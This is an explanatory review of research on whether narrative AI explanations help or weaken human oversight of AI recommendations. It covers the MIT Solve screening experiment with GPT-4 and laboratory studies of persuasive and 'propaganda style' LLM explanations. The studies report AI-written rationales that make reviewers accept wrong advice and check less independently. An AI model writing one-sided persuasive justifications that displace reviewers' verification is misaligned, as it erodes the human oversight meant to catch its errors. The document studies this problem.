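# Narrative and black-box AI recommendations as a basis for human oversight

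## What reviewers are shown and how their oversight is measured

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort loan requests, job applications or medical scans leave the final decision to a person. The AI system recommends an outcome, and a reviewer accepts or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) attributes the appeal of this arrangement to the assumption that AI systems make mistakes and people can correct them. Whether reviewers do so depends partly on what the software shows them. Some systems show only the recommendation, while others add reasons, and language models have made it very easy to produce a fluent paragraph of them.

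*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment comparing two ways of showing reviewers an AI recommendation. "Black-box AI" gives only the verdict, while "narrative AI" adds a written explanation. For example, a screener with a long queue of funding applications might see the word "reject" next to one of them, either alone or followed by a short explanation that the budget is thin and the team has no hospital partner. The application is the same in both versions, and the screener has the same power to overrule the AI.

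It isn't obvious which version leads to better review. If the application does name a hospital partner on page three, the paragraph exposes a mistake that the single word would have hidden. But a screener in a hurry may find the paragraph sensible and never turn to page three. Experts tend to favour giving reasons. Panellists in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) warned that without reasons, human overseers end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions.

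### Two senses of "black box"

The phrase "black box" can describe a model or a display. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it for a model that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are usually black boxes of the first kind. Lane and colleagues use the phrase for a recommendation that shows the screener a verdict without a rationale. Any model can produce such a recommendation.

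The distinction matters because adding a rationale changes only what reviewers see. Both versions in the funding experiment relied on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The model was therefore just as opaque to screeners who read a paragraph of reasons as to those who saw only a verdict. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that a large language model (LLM) generates its explanation along with its prediction, and that the explanation is not based on a separate analysis of the model. Researchers have had to test whether such explanations correctly describe what produced the verdict.

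A transparent model can also give a black-box recommendation. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and reports that a model of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts about as accurately. Anyone can follow those rules by hand, but if a court's software printed only "high risk", the judge would not see how the model reached that result.

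An experiment that compares bare verdicts with narratives tests different ways of displaying AI recommendations. If the narratives do not help, that is not evidence against transparent models, because the reviewers never saw one.

### Three kinds of explanation for one loan application

Reviewers can also be given reasons in quite different forms. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) works through an example in which a system refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 580, an annual income of $28,000 and existing debt of $10,000.

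An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation from input to output. According to Rudin, its designers constrain its form, for instance by allowing only a few variables. An invented example is the rule "refuse if the credit score is below 600 and income is below $35,000; otherwise approve". The loan officer can apply it to this applicant's score of 580 and income of $28,000 and arrive at the refusal, because the rule is the whole model. The officer can also see that the rule leaves out debt, so an officer who knows something alarming about the applicant's debts knows that the verdict has not taken it into account.

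A feature-based explanation shows how much each input counted for or against a prediction. The most common technique, SHAP, takes the difference between the prediction for an applicant and the model's average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. For the refused applicant, the figures are −0.35 for credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment, where a minus sign counts against approval. The officer can see that the credit score weighed most, but not how the model combines the inputs or what it would do with a slightly different applicant.

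A narrative explanation gives a rationale in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. An invented example for the same applicant might read: "We recommend refusal. A credit score of 580 suggests past trouble with repayments, and an income of $28,000 leaves little room for new instalments on top of $10,000 of debt. The applicant's employment record does not make up for this." This is by far the easiest of the three to read, but it includes claims that do not appear in the SHAP figures, such as the one about new instalments. The officer can check the score and the income against the file, but cannot tell from the file whether they led to the model's recommendation.

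Some narratives do start from feature-based figures. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) presents one credit applicant's SHAP values in three ways: as a list, as a flat description that reads the list out in order, and as a story. The story gives the same numbers a plot, in which the size of the loan is an initial worry, the applicant's age of 22 is the "strongest counterweight", and the remaining factors tip the balance towards approval. An example in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) goes a little further and ends with an interpretation of the SHAP values, remarking on the AI's emphasis on financial stability. In the funding competition, the language model made the recommendation as well as explaining it, so there was no list of figures to compare the prose with.

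### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

The agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the reviewer matches the AI's recommendation, is the simplest measure to calculate, but it shows very little about oversight. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and the reviewer agrees with it two-thirds of the time. Every final decision is correct if the reviewer disagrees only when the AI is wrong, but only a third are correct if the reviewer disagrees only when the AI is right.

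Final accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is also a flawed measure of oversight because it can rise without reviewers getting better at spotting mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy of a reviewer who cannot tell right advice from wrong and agrees with the AI at a fixed rate. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who agrees at random in 70% of cases can expect to be correct in 58% of them, and one who agrees in 90% can expect to be correct in 66%. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more compliant, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. Chance can also distort results in small samples. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases, a reviewer who follows its advice in seven cases picked at random has an 18.3% chance of outscoring it.

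Trust and satisfaction are even less direct measures of oversight. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for following the system's advice, since time pressure or self-confidence can determine that choice instead. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with help from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates it had classed as similar. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the example plates.

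Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which participants only had to guess what the AI would decide, a common test of whether an explanation helps people understand a system. In that version the preference reversed, and participants trusted the example plates more. This was one low-stakes task with online workers, so it doesn't establish that the preferred explanation is generally worse, but it does show that a satisfaction survey cannot replace a count of errors caught.

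Researchers have been slow to settle on a better measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and found 22. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and only eight reported how often people rejected correct advice.

### Errors caught and errors introduced

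The useful measures depend on whether the recommendation was correct. Over-reliance is following an incorrect recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A productive override is rejecting an incorrect recommendation and reaching the right decision as a result, which is the reason for having a reviewer. Appropriate reliance is following correct recommendations and overriding incorrect ones.

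These definitions apply to single decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for an overall agreement rate higher than the AI's accuracy. That usage can miss many errors, because a reviewer who agrees exactly as often as the AI is right may still accept some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones.

A reviewer's decision can match the AI's recommendation without being influenced by it. A screener who rejects an application after the AI recommends rejection may have been about to reject it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states formally that researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. In many experiments, participants therefore decide once before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. Researchers can then look only at cases where the first decision differed from the AI's,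 and count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own when it is wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces never collect an independent first judgment, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it.

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine how accurate the reviewer and the AI are together:

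team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

p is the AI's accuracy, a is the rate at which reviewers accept right advice, and o is the rate at which they override wrong advice. The first product covers the cases where the AI was right and the reviewer accepted its advice, and the second covers the productive overrides. Over-reliance is 1 − o, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept, and under-reliance is 1 − a, the share of right recommendations that they override.

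Suppose that reviewers who see only the AI's verdict accept 88% of right advice and override 40% of wrong advice (a = 0.88, o = 0.40). Suppose also that narratives make them more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, so that they accept 95% of right advice and override only 20% of wrong advice (a = 0.95, o = 0.20).

| AI accuracy (p) | Display | Team accuracy | Agreement rate | AI errors caught, per 1,000 cases | Right verdicts overturned, per 1,000 cases |
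|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Bare verdict | 0.784 | 82.4% | 80 of 200 | 96 |
| 0.80 | Narrative | 0.800 | 92.0% | 40 of 200 | 40 |
| 0.60 | Bare verdict | 0.688 | 76.8% | 160 of 400 | 72 |
| 0.60 | Narrative | 0.650 | 89.0% | 80 of 400 | 30 |

With the better AI, the narrative team is more accurate even though it catches half as many errors, because its reviewers overturn fewer correct recommendations. With the weaker AI, there are more errors to catch, and the bare-verdict team is more accurate. Compared with bare verdicts, narratives raise accuracy by 0.07 when the AI's recommendation is correct and lower it by 0.20 when it is wrong. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, the two displays tie when 0.07 × p = 0.20 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.74.

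The table also shows that at p = 0.80 the narrative team scores the same as the AI alone, because the reviewers make 40 new mistakes along with their 40 corrections. Reviewers who see only the verdict lower the score slightly. A reviewer improves on the AI only when productive overrides outnumber overrides of correct advice, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

The example holds a and o fixed while p changes, but with real reviewers a and o may change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on a strong AI and too little on a weak one. An organisation may also be mistaken about p. If it measures a system's accuracy at 80% and the applicants then change, it will depend on reviewers' error-catching, which the narratives had halved without anyone noticing.

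The same formula can be applied to real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With these rates, the formula gives a rise in team accuracy from about 0.624 to 0.654.

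Mishra and colleagues count this as a gain in "appropriate reliance", which they measure by whether the final decision is correct. They caution that it does not show people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Both figures are well below the 0.75 that participants would have scored by accepting all the advice. Across all conditions, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

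Separating a from o in this way requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Mishra and colleagues had three independent automotive experts decide the right answer for each car. Outside the laboratory that knowledge is often missing, since a lender rarely finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This may be partly why it remains tempting to count agreement.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, though some are usually worse than others. In the funding competition, a false positive is a weak application that passes and may take up an hour of a later judge's time, while a false negative is a strong application that the screener rejects and nobody may ever look at again. For lenders, wrongly approving an application can be the worse mistake. A sample narrative in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) justifies a refusal by citing a 70% credit risk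 against a 25% threshold for approval. A lender who chose that threshold to minimise expected losses would be treating a bad loan as three times as costly as refusing a good one.

Unequal harms like these can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. If the AI recommends rejecting 1,000 applications, 800 of them rightly, the same invented rates mean that screeners shown bare verdicts lose 120 strong applications and let 96 weak ones through. Screeners shown narratives lose 160 strong applications and let 40 weak ones through. They make 16 fewer mistakes in total, but bare verdicts are the better display if losing a strong application does more than 1.4 times as much harm as passing a weak one.

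## The MIT Solve field experiment

MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs yearly competitions for social ventures and helps the winners find funding. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applications. Staff first read every application and remove about half, outside judges score the rest, and the finalists pitch to a panel of experts. By 2024 the first reading had become more than the staff could manage. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested whether GPT-4 could help with this reading, and whether written reasons made its help more useful.

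The authors released new versions of the paper in 2025 and 2026. The experiment is the same in every version, but the conclusion about narratives has become less favourable each time.

### How GPT-4 reached its verdicts

Solve's screeners check five criteria and reject an application as soon as it fails one. First, the application must be complete, appropriate and intelligible. The venture must have at least a prototype, address the competition's question and depend on technology. Finally, the application must be good enough to merit an outside reviewer's time. Solve's staff told the researchers that they consider the prototype, question and technology criteria objective, and completeness and overall quality subjective.

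The researchers drew 48 applications at random from the 531 submitted to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. For each application, they gave GPT-4 five prompts, one per criterion, for a total of 240. Each prompt contained the competition's question, the application, and two examples from the previous year, one that met the criterion and one that failed it. GPT-4 had to reason step by step, then give a short rationale and a probability that the application met the criterion. The rationales were around 200 words long. The researchers set the pass mark at a probability of 75% for every criterion.

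Lane and colleagues chose that pass mark to match Solve's aim of removing more than half of the submissions. They call it somewhat arbitrary, because the percentages reflect how the model has learned to express certainty and are not true probabilities. They also instructed GPT-4 to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion. Both choices made the AI strict. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 applications (42%), while screeners working without its advice passed 68%. Following the AI therefore mostly meant rejecting more applications, so the experiment cannot fully separate deference to the AI from a general shift towards strictness.

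### What the screeners saw

The 228 screeners included 72 people the researchers counted as experts: 20 members of Solve's staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from the Aspire Leaders Program, which serves low-income, first-generation students around the world. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and a blog post by the technology consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, both call all 228 "experienced evaluators", although about two-thirds were not. The researchers counted the 72 as experts because of their connection with Solve, not because they had a background in health.

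Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or the same verdicts with rationales. After 12 minutes of training and three practice cases, they judged five to 15 applications in each condition. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. Screeners chose pass or fail, selected the failed criterion if they were rejecting, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They made 3,002 decisions, or about 62 per application.

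Despite its name, the "black-box" display showed a pass or fail on each of the five criteria. A screener who saw "fail" beside the prototype criterion knew which part of the application to check. The experiment therefore compares a marked checklist with the same checklist plus prose, and a good result for the checklist does not mean that a lone "reject" would work equally well.

Screeners in all three conditions, including the one without AI recommendations, could read the full application and open a tab with an AI-written summary of it. This does not favour one display over another, but the summary may have shaped what screeners thought of an application before they considered any verdict. The experiment therefore cannot show how people who had read only the original application would have responded to the AI's advice.

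### Agreement with the AI

Without advice, screeners reached the same decision as the AI in 54% of cases. Agreement rose to 73% with bare verdicts and 75% with narratives. Most of the increase therefore came from receiving a recommendation, and adding a narrative raised agreement by only two percentage points.

The main figure in the 2025 version, by Lane and colleagues, is that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to align with the AI's recommendations. That matches the 19-point increase from no advice to verdicts without explanations, so it does not measure the effect of explanations.

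The average combines kinds of recommendation with very different agreement rates. The table below gives these rates from the 2024 version, some of them calculated from its regression results.

| AI's recommendation | Applications | No advice | Bare verdict | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |
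| All rejections | 28 | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| All recommendations | 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Narratives made no difference to agreement when the AI recommended a pass. When it rejected an application on an objective criterion, agreement was slightly lower with narratives than with bare verdicts, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). When it rejected an application on a subjective criterion, narratives raised agreement by almost 12 points (p = 0.006), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 19 points, calculated from the published figures.

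Chance also made the overall gap look smaller than it was. Screeners in the bare-verdict condition happened to see more applications that the AI recommended passing, where agreement was highest. If both groups had seen the 48 applications in equal proportion, agreement would have been about 71% with bare verdicts and 74.5% with narratives, which is still a modest gap.

The 12-point effect comes from only 17 applications. The standard errors in the 2024 version are about the size one would get by treating every decision as independent, even though the same few applications appeared repeatedly and each screener made many decisions. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and a different 17 applications might have given a noticeably different figure.

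The evidence that narratives made screeners harsher overall is even weaker. Pass rates fell from 68% without advice to 62% with bare verdicts and 57% with narratives. Lane and colleagues report a highly significant test as proof that the two AI displays differ. But its degrees of freedom match those of a test of whether all three conditions are equal, and an effect of receiving any AI advice could produce that result. When the researchers account for each screener's leniency, the gap between the two displays shrinks from five percentage points to three, with a standard error of about two.

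Narratives swayed experts as well as non-experts. When the AI rejected an application on subjective grounds, experts were 12 points more likely to reject it after seeing a bare verdict than without advice, and 27 points more likely after seeing a narrative. For non-experts, the increases were 23 and 34 points. Experts did respond less to favourable narratives, which raised their pass rate by only 3 points, compared with 16 for non-experts. Narratives for subjective rejections influenced screeners who later reported little trust in the AI about as much as those who reported a lot.

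### The greater pull of recommendations to reject

The 2025 and 2026 versions both emphasise that the AI had most influence when it recommended rejection. This is true in percentage points. A recommendation to pass raised agreement by 10 points, while a recommendation to reject raised it by 22 points without a narrative and 27 with one.

But part of that difference comes from the starting points. Screeners already agreed with 78% of the AI's pass recommendations before seeing them, so agreement could rise by at most 22 points. They agreed with only 38% of its rejections, so agreement there could rise by up to 62 points. Pass recommendations removed 47% of the disagreement that would otherwise have existed, while rejections removed 35% without narratives and 44% with them. By this measure, recommendations to reject did not influence screeners more than recommendations to pass.

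The effect of the narrative is harder to explain away. Adding one to a verdict moved screeners only towards rejection, and only when the reason for rejection was a matter of opinion. Interviews with Solve's staff suggest that screeners tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear objective reason to reject it. A 200-word criticism may supply that reason. Okoone reports that the authors also point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejection can also feel safer because it commits nobody to anything.

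The results of this experiment do not distinguish those explanations from a simpler one. GPT-4 was much stricter than the screeners, so most of its disagreements with them were rejections, and there were few decisions that a favourable narrative could change. A better test would use an AI that is more lenient than its reviewers. If its favourable narratives also persuaded the reviewers, the asymmetry would be specific to pairing a strict AI with lenient screeners.

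### What the screeners were doing

The 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, attributes the loss of productive overrides to narratives "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The simplest support for this is the time screeners took. Those with narratives took about as long as those without advice (2 seconds less, with a standard error of 4), so any time they spent on rationales must have left less for everything else. If each of the five rationales ran to 200 words, reading them all would take around four minutes at a normal pace, which is longer than the timer allowed for the whole application. This doesn't show that screeners stopped checking, since some may have ignored the rationales or skimmed them for something to look up.

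The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except Solve's own staff, as a rough measure of how closely people examined an application. Clicking 2.7 times as often (one unit on the researchers' logarithmic scale) was associated with a pass rate about 20 percentage points lower. The interface may explain some of this difference, because screeners who rejected an application also had to select the criterion it had failed.

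Lane and colleagues report that when the AI rejected an application on objective grounds, more engaged screeners, as measured by clicks, were more likely to override it, particularly if they had narratives. They take this as early evidence of scrutiny, but their coefficients do not quite support that reading. Among screeners without advice, the same increase in clicking went with a 39-point fall in the pass rate for these applications. With narratives, the fall was 28.5 points smaller, but still about 11 points. Heavier clickers in the narrative condition therefore did not override the AI more often than lighter clickers did, although their decisions differed less from those of screeners without advice.

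For subjective rejections, the researchers found that clicking was associated with extra harshness when screeners saw only a verdict (−0.21), but found no significant extra effect when they saw a narrative (−0.12). They suggest that screeners with only a verdict looked for the reason behind it, while those with a narrative accepted the reason it gave. This is plausible and fits the idea that people read a narrative instead of checking. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so the difference between them is too small to show that screeners behaved differently in the two conditions.

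In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues report that the narratives' persuasiveness and their consistency across the five criteria drove screeners' agreement with the AI. They suggest that screeners used coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether the AI was right.

The experiment did not randomly assign persuasive narratives to applications, however. A venture with no product and a muddled plan gives GPT-4 plenty to criticise under every heading, so persuasive, consistent criticisms may simply reflect a weak application. A cleaner test would randomly give screeners either a persuasive or an unpersuasive rationale for the same verdict on the same application.

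If screeners did rely on the consistency of the five rationales, it was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. One model wrote all five from the same application, so a single misreading of what the venture does could affect every one. Consistency would be better evidence if separate reviewers, or at least different models, had produced the five judgments.

### Whether decisions improved

To measure quality independently, the researchers asked Solve's judges in 2024 to rate the 48 applications on four dimensions. Each judge rated six applications. The researchers then compared the average ratings of the applications that screeners passed with those of the applications that screeners rejected. A wider gap means that screeners separated strong applications from weak ones better.

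| Judges' rating | Gap with no advice | Gap with bare verdicts | Gap with narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice widened the gap. For innovativeness, it was 0.22 wider with bare verdicts than with no advice (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32) and 0.15 wider with narratives (0.05 to 0.26). For impact, it was 0.15 wider with bare verdicts (0.05 to 0.25) and 0.08 wider with narratives (−0.02 to 0.18). These intervals use the published standard errors, which are again too small because the 3,002 decisions share only 48 sets of ratings.

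Lane and colleagues conclude that bare verdicts outperformed both narratives and no advice. Their advantage over narratives is much less certain than their advantage over no advice. Narratives did slightly better on feasibility, and bare verdicts led on the other three ratings by at most 0.07, little more than one standard error.

This comparison was a supplementary analysis in 2024, and the main conclusions were about what kind of task suits AI. That year's conference version, also titled *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), concludes that AI can standardise decisions on objective criteria but that human oversight remains crucial for subjective ones. Both 2024 versions recommend "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning and using AI advice, which they distinguish from knowledge of the field.

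By 2025 Lane and colleagues had made oversight their central focus. They described a "human-AI oversight paradox", in which organisations add explanations to strengthen human judgment, but the explanations make people rely more on the AI. They reported that both AI displays led to better screening than no advice, but that narratives increased compliance without further improving quality. They also warned that narratives might lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

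The 2026 revision makes a stronger claim, quoted by Wright, that bare verdicts "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". It now measures decision quality against correct answers from an independent panel of experts, which had four members according to Okoone. Narratives made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, which reduced false positives while "substantially increasing false negatives", or wrongful rejections.

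Wright and Okoone give no number for that increase, no accuracy for any of the three conditions and no confidence intervals. Okoone reports the same agreement rates for the revision as for 2024, which suggests that the authors re-examined the original decisions against a new benchmark. A new benchmark can change the result without any new data. A mistake about a borderline application counts for little when the benchmark is an average of ratings, but counts as much as any other mistake when the benchmark is pass-or-fail.

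The 2024 figures give a rough limit on how much the narratives could have reduced accuracy compared with bare verdicts. In 1,000 applications with the same mix of recommendations, the AI would reject about 354 on subjective grounds. Screeners would follow it in about 156 of these cases with bare verdicts and 197 with narratives, so narratives would produce about 41 extra rejections. Accuracy would fall by about four percentage points if all 41 were mistakes, but it would rise if more than half were correct. The calculation ignores the small difference on objective rejections. It also assumes that narratives did not make screeners more lenient towards some of the 354 applications, and if they did, the loss of accuracy could be greater.

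Four points could still be enough to cancel out any gain from bare verdicts over no advice. But "improves" and "does not" can also describe two similar gains, one statistically significant and the other just short of it. The 2024 ratings for impact show that pattern at the 5% level. To establish that narratives are worse than bare verdicts, the revision would need to compare the two directly, application by application, and report the size of the difference.

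### How far the result carries

Comparing decisions with the expert panel's measures agreement with experts, not later success. None of the versions tracks whether the 48 ventures went on to improve anyone's health. The panel is a reasonable standard for Solve's immediate purposes, because the first reading is meant to choose applications that later judges will want to see. It is a less reliable guide to unconventional ideas, since experts may dislike these too. The 2025 warning that narratives could lead to the rejection of promising but unusual ventures therefore remains a hypothesis.

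The number of false negatives also depends on the pass mark. The researchers chose 75% so that the AI would reject more than half of the applications, but the panel may have had a more generous standard. If so, any display that made people follow the AI more closely would produce more wrongful rejections, regardless of its wording. With a pass mark of 60%, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, and the same narratives might have led to fewer wrongful ones. Repeating the analysis at several pass marks would show how much of the result comes from the narratives and how much from the pass mark.

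Time pressure probably favoured verdicts without explanations. Two and a half minutes is enough to check one doubtful criterion, but not to read a full set of rationales and compare them with the application. The researchers imposed the limit to make the conditions comparable, and it isn't unreasonable, since Solve's staff must review thousands of applications. A loan officer or doctor with 20 minutes for a case might use the same rationales differently. Okoone reports that the researchers want to test explanations at later stages of selection, where reviewers have fewer options, more information and more reason to verify the AI's output.

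Solve also usually has two screeners judge each application independently and meet if they disagree, so one person's mistaken rejection need not be final. The experiment left out this safeguard and counted each decision separately. It is unclear how well the safeguard would work with AI, because two screeners who read the same misleading narrative are more likely to make the same mistake, and then they wouldn't meet to discuss it.

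The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. A better model would presumably make fewer wrong recommendations, so compliance would do less harm, but it might also write more convincing defences of its remaining mistakes. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger. Estimating the balance would require knowing how often GPT-4's recommendations matched the panel's, and the press accounts do not give that figure.

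In *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of how AI affects innovation, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) already draw on this result to recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas, arguing that rationales reduce independent checking. That is a sensible precaution for a process like Solve's, where the AI is strict, screeners have little time per case and losing a good idea is a serious error. Little is lost by withholding rationales, because screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts did about as well or better on nearly every measure.

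The case against explanations is weaker where wrongful approvals are the main danger. According to Okoone, the authors suggest that explanations could be useful in fraud detection, compliance and quality control, where an organisation may welcome more cautious reviewers. They also propose alternatives to a one-sided rationale, such as giving reasons both for and against. But the experiment tested only rationales that defended the AI's verdict, and only in a single health competition.

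## Laboratory experiments with explanations written by language models

The MIT Solve researchers needed outside experts to decide which applications deserved to pass, whereas researchers in a laboratory can choose cases with known answers, control how often the AI is wrong and count the errors people catch. Several teams have compared an AI recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus an explanation from a language model in this way. The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy when people predicted incomes and school results or solved visual puzzles, but they helped a great deal with logic questions.

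### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the wording of an explanation matters. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant made 20 decisions with the help of predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half used census details to judge whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half used details such as study time and absences to judge whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. GPT-4o was right in roughly 72–76% of the census cases and 67–69% of the student cases.

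Participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one of three kinds of explanation. For the neutral kind, the researchers asked GPT-4o only to explain its prediction. For the mildly persuasive kind, they asked for a persuasive style, and for the extreme kind, a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

One census case shows how the texts differed. A married executive aged 28 has a degree and about $32,000 in capital gains, and works 28 hours a week. In all three versions, GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Her short working week is an obvious reason to doubt this. The neutral text included this objection, followed by the possibility that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. The mildly persuasive text presented the short week as a possible sign of a high hourly wage. The extreme text described it as a strategic choice and compared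 her degree to "a sword of triumph". A participant shown only the prediction would have seen the 28 hours in the table without any text playing them down.

Even the "neutral" explanation was therefore an argument for the verdict. It is also the closest of the three to what an employer would probably use, since few employers would want explanations written as propaganda.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. The results supported neither hypothesis. The display did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but persuasive wording did not add to the effect. Neutral explanations were the only ones that significantly increased this rate compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the effect was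 weaker with extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays (p = 0.44), but the experiment could have missed a small difference. With 80 people per display, 20 decisions each and accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error on a comparison between two displays is at least three percentage points, which is about the size of the loss that narratives might have caused in the Solve experiment.

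In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which suggests that people became less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Accuracy can stay flat despite this loss of discernment, because agreeing with the AI more often by itself raises accuracy if the AI is usually right. When the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls only if agreement with its wrong predictions rises more than 2.3 times as much as agreement with its right ones.

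About 30% of participants scored higher than the AI when they saw the bare prediction, and 31% did with neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% with mildly persuasive explanations and 24% with extremely persuasive ones. That gap is five or six people per display and could easily be due to chance. The effect on speed was clearer, as participants took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

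GPT-4o was out of date by the time the experiment ended, so Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They found broadly similar differences in tone and persuasiveness between the three kinds of text. They therefore doubt that newer models would change the pattern, but they have not tested the newer texts on people.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Participants who predict a stranger's income have to guess a lot and can rarely prove an explanation wrong, but they can work out the answer to a puzzle for themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of puzzle. In RAVEN matrices, which are grids of shapes that follow hidden rules, the solver chooses the missing panel from eight options. In logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the solver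 reads a short argument and chooses among four answers.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

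The explanations made people slightly more confident in their answers, by a fifth of a point, but did not improve the answers. Some of the explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the puzzle that most affected the AI's answer, so the rise in confidence is not specific to prose.

For the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI gave to each option. In a third experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with the AI's answer, shown either by itself or with an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by human experts, or probabilities. In both experiments, each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six.

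The table gives the results for the displays most relevant here. "Errors corrected" counts productive overrides, which are harder in this task than in a yes-or-no task because a participant who rejects the AI's answer still has to choose among the others.

| Task and display | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
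| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: bare answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

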